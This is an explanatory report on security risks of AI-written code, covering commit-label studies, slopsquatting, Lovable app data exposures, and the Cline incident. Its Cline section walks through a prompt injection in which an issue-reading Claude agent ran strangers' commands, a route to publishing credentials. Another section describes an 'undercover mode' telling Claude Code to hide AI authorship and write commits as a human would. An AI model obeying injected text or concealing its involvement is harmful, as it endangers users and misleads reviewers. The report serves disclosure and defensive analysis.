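Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab uses commit labels to count the flaws that AI tools introduce. Its Vibe Security Radar is named after vibe coding, in which a programmer accepts an AI's code with little or no review. The radar takes vulnerabilities from public databases and finds the commit that fixed each one. It then uses Git's record of which commit last changed each line to trace the lines altered by the fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw. It checks that commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line, a bot's email address or a typical phrase in the message. A language model then analyses the fix to identify the flaw and assess whether the labelled commit caused it or only changed the same file.

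Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a news article from April 2026, reported 74 confirmed cases from more than 43,000 advisories. Fourteen cases were critical and 25 were high severity. March 2026 had 35 cases, more than all of 2025. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, later showed 78 cases from 46,831 advisories for the period up to 24 March. Only 24% of those advisories came with a fix, so the radar could not trace the rest.

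The increase could have happened without AI tools getting worse. Hanqing Zhao, the graduate researcher who founded the project, said that Claude Code alone had written over 4% of the previous month's public commits on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and that its share was growing. Reports of flaws in general also jumped. GitHub's reviewed database gained at most 422 advisories in any month of 2025, but Segal and colleagues counted at least 1,366 a month from March to July 2026.

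The count also depends on which tools label their work and whether people remove the labels. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao said that Claude Code appeared most often mainly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 300 security advisories, and Zhao's team knew that its developers relied heavily on vibe coding. But the developers had removed most of the traces, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true total was five to ten times the 74 cases found, or roughly 400 to 700. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he said that the 74 cases were a lower bound and not a ratio, because the remaining advisories were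 not necessarily about human-written code.

Suppose two tools each introduce ten flaws, and one labels all its commits while the other labels a tenth of them. The radar would find about ten flaws from the first tool and one from the second. A manager who chose a tool by these figures would pick the one that labels fewer of its commits, and a supplier could make its tool look safer by no longer labelling them.

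The same bias can also make a tool look good. Segal and colleagues looked at the commits that advisories cite, which are usually the repairs, and found AI labels in 448 advisories, 306 of which (68%) involved Claude. They warn against reading this as market share, since tools differ in how consistently they add labels. Claude tops the lists of both flaws and fixes because it routinely labels its commits.

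Flaws per line of code are a better measure of risk than a count of labelled cases. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programmers' sessions with coding agents, ran a code scanner before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when a person and an agent shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. This comparison supports giving vibe-coded changes extra review, which a truthful label makes easier, although scanner warnings are not confirmed flaws.

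### Whether models repeat their mistakes

Zhao also argues, in Georgia Tech's article, that the same bugs turn up in different projects because millions of developers use the same models. An attacker could find a flaw once and then search thousands of other projects for it.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. Their hypothetical attacker can use a website but cannot see its code. The attacker first uses the model that built the site to write many other apps, scans them for flaws, and makes a table of which flaws tend to accompany which visible features, such as a login page or a checkout. The attacker then looks up the likely flaws for the target's visible features.

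The team tried this on apps from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and used two code scanners to determine which flaws each app had. The table correctly predicted at least one flaw in 69.4% of apps according to one scanner and 72.5% according to the other. Randomly guessing the same number of flaws did so in 10.1% and 20.3% of apps, respectively. The predictions remained useful for kinds of app that the attacker had not practised on. For example, a table built only from blogs, dashboards and other sites still helped predict flaws in online shops. The attack is also cheap, as results stopped improving after about 20 practice apps and the whole study cost $419.40.

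The successes counted here are matches with scanner warnings, not break-ins. The team checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that 82% of one scanner's and 74% of the other's pointed to real insecure patterns, though an attacker might not be able to exploit them. The apps came from a benchmark, so a real product that people have edited for months may be less predictable.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the deployed apps it examined and traced the flaws to eight recurring failures. Researchers also found the same flaw in many apps built with Lovable, a service that generates apps from a description.

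Invented package names are a more exact test, because two models either produce the same name or do not. Programmers install ready-made packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name, uploads malware under it and waits for someone to follow the recommendation. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

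Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist at the time, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The nonexistent packages had 2,282 different names, 104 of which all five models produced. Those 104 names accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of nonexistent packages, or 42%. A malicious package published under one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models.

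Together these studies support a weaker version of Zhao's argument. Models repeat errors often enough for an attacker to prepare in advance, and rival models share some errors. But all five models share only a minority of the invented names, and the table of likely flaws missed every flaw in more than a quarter of the apps. An attacker who finds one bug has a good idea of where to look next, but still has to check each target.

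### Whether labels help attackers find the flaws

Even if AI-written code shares flaws, labels do not necessarily help attackers find them. Slopsquatting works without labels, because the attacker registers a package name that AI models invent and waits for victims to install it. In the attack on websites, the target's code is private, so the attacker cannot see its commit labels.

An attacker who can read the labels in a public repository can also read the code. If they know what a flawed line looks like, they can search for it directly and find it whether a person or a model wrote it, labelled or not. Filtering by label first would narrow the search, but it would miss most of OpenClaw's AI-written code, for example.

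Labels would be more useful to attackers for flaws that are hard to search for. Zhao mentions agents that build a feature without any authentication. There is no single faulty line to search for, so an attacker has to understand how the program works, which takes time or paid use of an AI model. Labels could help the attacker choose which projects to examine first. Filtering by label is easy. Segal and colleagues used ordinary keyword searches to find about 240,000 commits with traces of AI tools. The benefit will shrink as AI writes more code, because a label that appears on most projects no longer narrows the search.

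A label that names the model could also help an attacker tailor an attack. A company may keep its website's code private but publish other software with labels that name Claude or Copilot. An attacker could guess that the same tool built the website and prepare a table of that model's likely flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues measured how much a correct guess helps by deliberately using the wrong model's table. The share of an app's flaws that the table predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points on average. The wrong table still predicted nearly three-quarters as much as the right one, so knowing the model helps, but an attacker can predict many flaws without it.

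None of these studies reports an attacker who chose targets by their commit labels, and Georgia Tech cites no such attack to support Zhao's warning. But the studies did not look for such attackers, and someone who copies public repositories and searches them on their own computer leaves little trace of what they searched for.

Churilov's study contains an accidental experiment on a related question, whether publishing a list of weaknesses attracts attackers. Churilov sent the shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026, planning to give them time before publication. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed up until 7 November. By then, people had registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each group. In the main comparison, which used names of similar length and frequency, none of 87 published names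 had gained a package, compared with two of 101 unpublished ones.

Publication had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. It could reliably detect only an increase from about 1% to 10.5%. Few people may have noticed the list, since its archive had 20 downloads. Attackers could also make their own list by questioning the models, at an estimated cost of $1,160. Attackers do use such names. Someone published a malicious package under one of the invented names after the test, and the models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

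### Two disputes over who adds the label

In 2026 Microsoft and Anthropic both faced criticism over labels, Microsoft for adding too many and Anthropic for removing them.

In March Microsoft gave its code editor, VS Code, a setting, off by default, that adds Copilot as co-author to commits containing AI-generated code. In April a product manager proposed switching it on for everyone, in its broadest form, and a colleague, Dmitriy Vasyura, approved the change on 16 April. The news site It's FOSS reported that Microsoft did not mention the change in the release notes or notify users. Some programmers then found Copilot credited for work they had done themselves. Vasyura acknowledged that the editor should not credit AI with changes it had not made, or add labels when a user had disabled AI features. According to TechRadar, version 1.119 made the labels optional again.

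False labels are bad for defenders. A reviewer who gives labelled changes extra attention wastes time on code a human wrote, and a researcher who counts flaws by label attributes some of them to the wrong author. False labels also mislead attackers who filter by label, but this is no reason to add them, since an attacker loses little by checking a few extra projects.

Anthropic's case came to light on 31 March 2026, when the company accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source in a routine update. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline from the maker of another coding agent, reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging. One file described an "undercover mode" found only in the version for Anthropic's employees. It turns on unless the employee is working in a repository on an internal list, and nobody can force it off. In this mode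 Claude Code leaves out the co-author line. In instructions preserved in a public copy titled *source dump of claude code*, Anthropic also told the model not to mention codenames, unreleased versions or internal projects. The model was not to use the phrase "Claude Code" or mention that the author was an AI, and was to write commit messages "as a human developer would".

On one reading, undercover mode protects internal names. A comment at the top of the file states this purpose, and some commenters on the forum Hacker News found it convincing. Anthropic's employees test unreleased models while contributing to public projects, and a codename in a public commit is almost impossible to retract. finisky argues that the mode has no off switch for this reason, because failing to activate it when needed reveals a secret permanently, whereas activating it unnecessarily only omits a line of credit.

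Critics on the same forum saw an AI posing as a human programmer. In *VibeGuard*, Xie (2026) objects on practical grounds that reviewers cannot tell which files an AI wrote, and therefore which might need closer inspection. The file supports both readings. Its purpose explains why Anthropic hid the codenames, but not why it also hid the AI's involvement. According to finisky, Claude Code's normal label substitutes a public model name when it does not recognise the model, so Anthropic could have kept a plain "Claude" label. A complete ban is simpler and leaves the model less room for error, but it deprived the projects that received the code of information they might have wanted.

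The stated purpose is to protect unreleased model names, not to hide vulnerable code from attackers. Those names are commercial secrets, so in Swire's terms the motive for silence was competitive. A label that said only that an AI had helped would have kept the names secret and still alerted reviewers.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, now uses a label of this kind. The rule grew out of a 2025 meeting where senior developers agreed that a human must answer for every contribution and that contributors should disclose the tools they use. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the written rule arrived with Linux 7.0 and required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the AI tool's name and the model version.

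On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed removing those details, in a message titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*. He complained that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, because most people outside the core group ignored the rule. But he accepted that a plain label would still prompt reviewers to look carefully.

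Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. The project could find the affected commits if a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either use would matter. He reported that 706 commits in a test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, carried the label, and said the project should either enforce the rule or abandon it.

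The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed abandoning the label because the data were unreliable and nobody had a clear use for them. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of code-generating tools, and that the guidance should continue to say so. The project kept the label but adopted Brauner's simpler form, "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Only a person can certify this, and that person takes full responsibility for the change.

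Corbet's second reason applies Zhao's argument to defenders. If a model repeats a flaw, the model's name on a commit helps maintainers find the code to check, just as it could help an attacker. The new label omits the name, so it removes this benefit for both. The kernel's developers did not make the change for security, and they may have lost little, because a record that covers a small part of the AI-written code is a poor basis for a search. For their own code, companies can keep the model's name in an internal record and publish only the plain label.

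Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) suggested that contributors state how they used a model instead of which model they used, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". A reviewer could then distinguish a change that a model designed and wrote from one where it only helped with the tests. An attacker would also learn which changes relied most on AI, but would not have the model's name, which they would need to choose a table of likely flaws.

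### Detecting AI-written code by its style

Labels will matter less if software can recognise AI-written code without them. Georgia Tech said in April 2026 that it was building models to do this from variable names, function structure and error handling. Zhao also wants to use commit patterns across a project. This would let the radar examine projects whose developers remove the labels, and would reduce the bias against tools that label their code. Kordonsky and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that outsiders can often also identify which model was used.

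Attackers could use the same detection methods, so leaving out a label would no longer hide much from them. Their detector could also be less accurate than the one maintainers need. If a detector is wrong one time in five, an attacker who uses it to decide which projects to examine first wastes some effort, but a maintainer who uses it to enforce a disclosure rule will accuse honest contributors. Coding style also cannot show whether a person reviewed the code or accepts responsibility for it, so maintainers would still have to ask contributors.

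## The public showcase of apps built with Lovable

Lovable, the Swedish company that generates apps from descriptions, disclosed AI's part in whole products, whereas a commit label marks only one change to a program. Many of its customers have never programmed. In early 2025 the company displayed customers' apps on a public site called Lovable Launched. A listing gave the app free publicity and advertised Lovable, but it also gave strangers the app's address and revealed that an AI had written it, quite possibly for someone with no training in security.

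### The flaw and the scan

Many web apps keep their database behind a server that fetches only what each user may see. Lovable's apps usually had no such server. The visitor's browser sent requests straight to a database, often one hosted by Supabase, and access was limited by rules in the database known as row-level security. For example, a rule might let customers read only their own orders. If the rules are missing or badly written, a stranger can read everybody's orders. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, who thought the odds of getting this design right were extremely low.

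Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed the problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He could read the email addresses of about 500 users. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and took the site down for a time.

Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wanted to know whether other Lovable apps had the same flaw. The showcase's own database also lacked proper rules, so they could download its whole list of apps. Their script visited 1,645 homepages, recorded which outside services each one contacted, and tested whether those services would return data that should have been protected. By the next day it had found 303 exposed endpoints (addresses where programs request data) in 170 apps. The exposed data included names, phone numbers,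 payment details and secret keys for paid AI services, which a thief could use to run up bills in the owner's name.

### What a 10.3% hit rate is worth

Of the 1,645 apps, 170 (10.3%) were exposed, so an attacker working through the list would find an open database about once in ten tries. If the exposed apps are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one in *n* tries is 1 − 0.897^*n*, or 66% after ten apps and 89% after twenty.

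Palmer and Low's script found only the easiest flaws, because it loaded each app's homepage, sent a few requests and never logged in. The 91% rate in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* came from a much deeper search. That team had the source code and used 2.85 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) on 200 apps, or about 14 million per app.

There is no good comparison rate for web apps in general. The nearest figures are for mobile apps that use Firebase, a Google database that apps can also contact directly. In 2018 the security firm Appthority found open databases in 3,046 of about 28,500 such apps, or 10.7%, according to Android Central's *Thousands of Android and iOS apps are leaking your data*. Comparitech later found them in 11,730 of 155,066 apps, or 7.6%, though only 2.8% leaked information about users. Both studies predate AI app builders.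 The similar rates suggest that much of the problem comes from letting apps contact the database directly, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

The comparison may make Lovable look better than it should. Every app in the Firebase studies used the database, while Palmer and Low counted all the showcased apps, some of which may have had no database. If so, the rate among apps with a database would be higher than 10.3%. The figure also may not hold for Lovable apps outside the showcase, which may be less polished but may also store less data.

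An attacker can find a flawed site faster by using the showcase than by picking websites at random, since most websites do not have this kind of database. Suppose one site in 500 has the flaw. Finding one would take 500 attempts on average at random, compared with about ten using the showcase. AI's tendency to repeat its errors makes the list more useful, but even without that, an attacker could still use the list to find apps that share a risky design.

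### Finding the apps without the showcase

An attacker could also have found Lovable apps in other ways. *Methodology*, an October 2025 account by the security company Escape, describes several. Escape collected about 4,000 apps from the showcase, then more from Reddit and from lists of addresses under the app builders' own domains. It also worked out three ways to recognise a Lovable app from the outside, and looked for matches on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The showcase gave Escape plenty of examples to study, but anyone could get a few by building apps with Lovable.

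The vibe-coded applications study searched public code for a simpler clue, the line of metadata in Lovable projects that names Lovable as the author.

In May 2026 the security firm Red Access described an even easier method. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify let customers host apps on the services' own domains. Red Access found thousands of apps by searching Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms, according to a Wired passage quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*.

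The two main reports of Red Access's results differ. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Wired describes the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security, nearly 2,000 of which seemed to reveal private data. The hit rate is about 1.3% by Axios' account and 0.5% by Wired's. Both are far below the showcase's 10.3%, but the gap does not measure the value of the showcase, because Red Access was looking for apps that anyone could open, not for badly guarded databases. Base44 told Axios that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

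A competent attacker could therefore probably have assembled a list without the showcase, but the showcase saved that work. An app that people promote is also more likely to have users, and therefore data worth stealing, whereas a search by domain also returns abandoned experiments.

This sorting matters more as the number of apps grows. Lovable reported over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. That year it also announced, in a notice reproduced by CommunityOne, that search engine crawlers could now read existing apps automatically. Both changes make it easier to find a Lovable app but harder to pick out one worth attacking.

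### The people who used the list

The people known to have used the showcase this way were looking for flaws to report or publicise. On 14 April 2025 a second engineer, Danial Asaria, posted on X that he had "hacked" several sites from Lovable's recommendation page. Albergotti reports that Asaria found home addresses, personal debts and secret keys in 47 minutes. *Vibe Break Chapter IV*, a blog post from a software-testing company, quotes him as saying he had acted as "a curious dev with 15 lines of Python". Unlike Palmer and Low, who had written to Lovable in March, he announced the weakness to Lovable and to potential attackers at the same time.

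A year later, the maker of the vibeAudit scanner checked 40 apps from public showcases and lists of hackathon winners, all built with Lovable or one of three other AI tools. Birol_Dev reports in *We scanned 40 AI-built production apps* that eight of them (20%) had at least one critical flaw. With so few apps, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, so the result does not show that showcased apps had become less secure. The post withheld the apps' names.

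Palmer called Asaria's test active exploitation, but in June 2025 CISA recorded only a proof of concept, meaning that somebody had shown the attack worked. Criminals may have used the list too. They would have had no reason to announce it, and an app owner who had never heard of row-level security would be unlikely to notice a stranger reading the database.

The list also helped defenders. Palmer and Low used it to show within a day that Linkable's problem was widespread. Otherwise, Lovable might have treated it as one customer's mistake. Restricting the showcase to a smaller audience would have defeated its purpose, which was publicity. Lovable could instead have tested each app before displaying it. This would have delayed the publicity slightly and made the list much less useful to attackers looking for targets.

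### Lovable's response

Lovable acknowledged Palmer's email on 24 March 2025 but, by his account, never answered it. After Asaria's post, Palmer and Low sent a formal notice that they would publish in 45 days, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. On 24 April Lovable introduced a security scan that checked whether an app's database had access rules, but not whether the rules worked. A month later Palmer tested Linkable again and could still read users' data. He could also add a record of his own marked as paid.

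On 29 May Palmer published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. His advisory, *CVE-2025-48757*, explained the weakness and how to fix it but left out attack scripts. The public entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

This objection has some merit. Albergotti points out that online services have traditionally been liable for security, rather than the tools used to build them. But he faults Lovable for promising security, since it had told users in April that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". Palmer was not neutral either, because his employer stood to gain from bad news about Lovable, but Asaria and Escape found the flaw too.

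If customers are responsible, the CVE was a poor way to reach them, though people who search for vulnerable sites do read CVEs. No automatic update could repair the customers' apps, because the right rules depend on who is supposed to see what in each one. The owners had to write the rules themselves or get help, and many had chosen Lovable because they could not program. The case is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's example of mechanical locks than to ordinary software, except that Lovable knew who its customers were and could have written to all of them, as Palmer urged.

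### Two findings in 2026

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an educational app featured on Lovable's Discover page, another public gallery. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app had over 100,000 views and exposed 18,697 user records, including student accounts from two campuses of the University of California. Its login check worked backwards, giving anonymous visitors full access and blocking people who had signed in. Khan wrote to Lovable's support staff, who closed his ticket without replying. According to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, the company's position was that users must deal with security problems before they publish.

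Khan examined only one app, so his finding can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are among apps on the Discover page. It does show that an app could attract a large audience in Lovable's own gallery despite a flaw that simply visiting it without an account would have revealed.

The second case involved a setting that users misunderstood. On 3 March 2026 a researcher told Lovable's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, that anybody with a free account could read other users' public projects, including the source code and sometimes database passwords. Lovable fixed the problem for new projects, but old ones were still exposed 48 days later.

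Lovable first called the exposure intentional. It then explained, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that "public" had originally covered a project's code and the owner's chats with the AI, but many users thought it covered only the finished app. By December 2025 the company had made projects private by default, but in February it accidentally reopened access to the chats. One affected project belonged to a Danish non-profit, and its database held real people's names, job titles and payment identifiers.

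A showcase listing mainly helps attackers choose a target, which they still have to test. Source code helps them tailor an attack, and a password in it may let them straight in. Owners who chose "public" to attract visitors therefore disclosed far more than they intended, and the extra detail brought them no publicity.

### The founder who said he was under attack

Also in March 2025, a founder who had said publicly that AI wrote all the code for his product posted "Guys, I'm under attack". He reported that people were bypassing the subscription, using up his paid access to other services and corrupting his database, and that repairs were taking him longer than usual because he was not technical. Critics blamed the belief that someone can run a product without understanding how it works. Announcing AI's part in the product may also have attracted the attackers.

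In his posts, he described how he had built the product and then reported attacks, but the posts do not show why the attackers came. Some may have expected AI-written code to be weak, or wanted to embarrass someone who had boasted about it. Others may have come because the posts were popular, and would have tried any product that suddenly drew attention. Automated scanners also probe new sites constantly, whatever their founders write, and could have found any weaknesses visible from outside.

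Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, raises the same difficulty. Its creator had announced that he "didn't write a single line of code", and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on the practice, reports that the security company Wiz then found its database open, with 1.5 million access tokens exposed. But Moltbook was also famous by then, and that alone could have led Wiz to examine it. Separating the effect of the announcement from that of fame would require comparing similar products with similar publicity, where only some of the makers had mentioned AI.

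## The public settings file of Cline's AI issue reader

Investigators can rarely tell what an attacker read before an attack, but the attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool, left enough public records for a good estimate.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to their project on GitHub. When someone filed an issue (a bug report or a request), the agent read it, looked into it and drafted a first response, which saved the maintainers work. Cline develops its software in the open, so the agent's settings file was public too. It showed that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, what its instructions were, which tools it could use, and that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing an issue. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) recounts how he noticed late that month that these settings were dangerous, and what happened when he tried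 to tell Cline.

### How a problem report could lead to the publishing credentials

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker's text may be in a bug report or, as in later cases, hidden in a research paper or a job application. The damage depends on who can give the model text and what the model can do.

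Any stranger could write the issues that Cline's agent read, and the agent could run commands on its host machine, even though sorting issues did not require that ability. A stranger could therefore file an issue that led the agent to run the stranger's program. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, Claude ran the program every time.

The programmer Simon Willison explains in a blog post (Willison, 2026) that the agent's job had no access to Cline's publishing credentials. But it shared a store of saved files with another automated job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave tampered files in the store. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials, which could also publish the regular versions of Cline that users install. Khan notes that every step was a known technique. The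 agent was new only in that it made these systems easier to reach. Previously, an attacker would have had to contribute code or compromise a maintainer.

### From the private report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately through GitHub on 1 January 2026 and emailed Cline's security address the same day, but nobody answered. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January and to its chief executive on 18 January. When he tried the security address again on 7 February, he received only a ticket number. He published a full account on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

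The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold credentials for publishing Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on. On 11 February Cline told him that it had replaced all the credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. Cline was wrong about one credential, a token (a password for programs) for the package registry npm. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff had deleted the wrong token. They then checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one.

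At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only functional change was a line that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent. Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), says the company published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, after it had been available for about eight hours.

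*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, which is roughly normal traffic. A report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the package about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker did not have to lure anybody, because people and automated systems were fetching the latest version as usual. Some of the downloads will have been to machines that nobody uses for daily work, but Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

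Cline's advisory rated the severity low. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs agreed that the impact was low. He told The Hacker News that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the release did not start its background service. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, called OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, because it has broad access to a machine and is designed to keep running. Plate's point about the background service weakens this objection. But the rating reflects only what the attacker chose to do, since the same line could have installed a program that steals passwords.

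It could also have been worse if the attacker had acted earlier. Most people use Cline as a code editor extension, and the company had recently celebrated five million installations. Until 9 February, the attacker could probably have used the stolen credentials to publish a malicious extension too. Cline then replaced the extension credentials, so by 17 February only the command-line program was still exposed.

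### What the attacker had probably read

Cline removed the agent on 9 February, the day Khan published his blog post, which left readers of the post about half an hour to attack the agent. The person who published the release on 17 February used a token that somebody had obtained earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) suggests that the post triggered the attack. It opens with the post and says that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days later, but the flaw was gone by then.

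There is also direct evidence of an earlier attack. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, searched an archive of GitHub activity with an AI agent's help. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he reports that an unknown account filed an issue containing a prompt injection on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The account's name imitated that of GitHub's own automation. Within about five minutes, its owner closed the issue and retitled it "user error". Khan had separately noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, with traces pointing to an attack tool he had released himself.

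The attacker could have learned of the flaw from Khan's tests. On 2 January he had tried the attack in a copy of Cline's project to avoid touching the real one, but the copy was public, so anyone who found it could see his test issues. He confirmed to Bargury that "my test repo was public until recently". He also said that the attacking account was not his.

The primary accounts therefore rule out the blog post as the source for the attack on 28 January, but they do not prove that the public copy was the source. The attacker might have found the flaw independently. A day earlier, the attacker had used the same account to try a different attack on a test project of the software company New Relic, and so was already looking for weaknesses in public automation. The security company Aikido had also described the general mistake in Cline's settings. But the attacker's text closely matched Khan's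 tests, including the made-up name of a helper program. Two people are unlikely to invent the same name, so the public copy is by far the most likely source.

The account's owner may also have published the release of 17 February, but this is less certain. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), Bargury's working log, gives medium confidence to the claim that the attacker found the flaw through the public copy, but low confidence to the claim that the same person made the release, because there is no direct evidence. The report he published a day later expresses high confidence in the whole sequence but does not add that evidence. SafeDep says in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token.

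Khan's post could still have influenced the timing of the release. Somebody who already held the token may have used it to show that Cline's assurances were wrong. The anonymous email of 10 February and the harmless payload would both fit this explanation, but no public evidence connects the sender of the email to the release.

### Presence, configuration and vulnerability

Outsiders could learn that an AI agent read Cline's issues, how Cline had configured it, and that a particular attack worked on it. These disclosures came from different sources and helped the attacker to different degrees.

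Disclosing the agent's presence gave attackers little help, because the agent replied to issues from strangers and anyone could have found it by filing one. Hiding it would have meant passing off its replies as a person's, and would have worked only against attackers who didn't try to find out.

The configuration was more useful. An attacker could have learned by trial and error that the agent followed strangers' instructions and could run commands, though this would have left some suspicious issues behind. The agent also shared a store of files with the nightly job. That would have been much harder to discover from outside, but another of Cline's public files revealed it. Khan's account indicates that he tested only the first step, getting the agent to run a program. The attacker still needed a way to get from there to the credentials, which Cline's own files provided.

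With the public files, Khan could also build a working copy of the agent, pay for his own access to Claude and test the attack as often as he liked without Cline noticing. An attacker could do the same, so Aitel's objection to Swire, that software never faces a true first attack, applies here.

Khan's test copy probably contributed most to the attack of 28 January, because it showed that the agent was vulnerable and supplied text that worked. The agent's settings had been public for 38 days by then, and no earlier attack on it is known. The attacker seems to have been capable of finding the flaw without the copy, which may only have made the attack happen sooner. But the timing mattered, because Cline was still ignoring the warning when the attack came.

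The test copy was also the easiest of these disclosures to avoid. Khan could probably have learned just as much from a private copy, and nobody else needed to see his tests. The blog post disclosed more than the copy did, including how to reach the credentials, but Cline read it and removed the agent. Although publishing a working attack before the owner has a fix is normally risky, Khan had already tried private disclosure for over five weeks and had seen signs that someone else was exploiting the flaw.

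### Whether Cline should have hidden the settings

The security company Mindgard argues for keeping an agent's instructions secret because their exact wording materially helps an attacker, who can learn some of the agent's limits by questioning it but cannot reconstruct its detailed rules. That is plausible for an agent whose safety depends on such rules. But Cline's agent had a simpler weakness that rewording its instructions would not have fixed, because it accepted text from anyone and could run commands.

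Cline could have run the agent from a private project and kept its settings there. This would have hidden the route to the credentials from both the attacker and Khan, who reported the flaw 11 days after Cline introduced it. Without the file, an outsider could have confirmed the flaw only by attacking the real agent. Khan was careful not to do this, according to an update quoted by the AI Incident Database, but a criminal would not have hesitated. Hiding the settings would therefore have hindered honest researchers more than attackers, at least for the first step of the attack.

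Still, publishing the file made Cline safer only once Cline acted on what readers found. For 39 days, it had the risks of openness without the main benefit. Mindgard had also warned Cline earlier about the same kind of weakness. According to *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025), Mindgard told Cline in August 2025 that prompt injection could make its coding tool run an attacker's code. Mindgard published the finding in November, about five weeks before Cline set up an agent to read strangers' issues.

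A wider attack that began four days after the Cline release shows that attackers do use public settings files to choose targets. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account that presented itself as an autonomous AI research agent. From 21 February to 2 March 2026, it scanned public projects for faulty automation, using a list of 47 patterns. It attacked at least seven projects, including some belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog, and ran its own code in most of them. The most severe damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attacker stole a credential, took over the project and deleted years of releases. Most of the weaknesses were in ordinary automation without an AI agent, so a rule that hid only AI settings would have done little to stop the attack.

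Defenders were also reading these files. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's scanner flagged Trivy's weakness on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. An attacker can use a finding like this immediately, but a defender has to get it to someone who will fix the weakness. Automated scanning helps both of them find weaknesses faster, but it doesn't speed up maintainers' responses.

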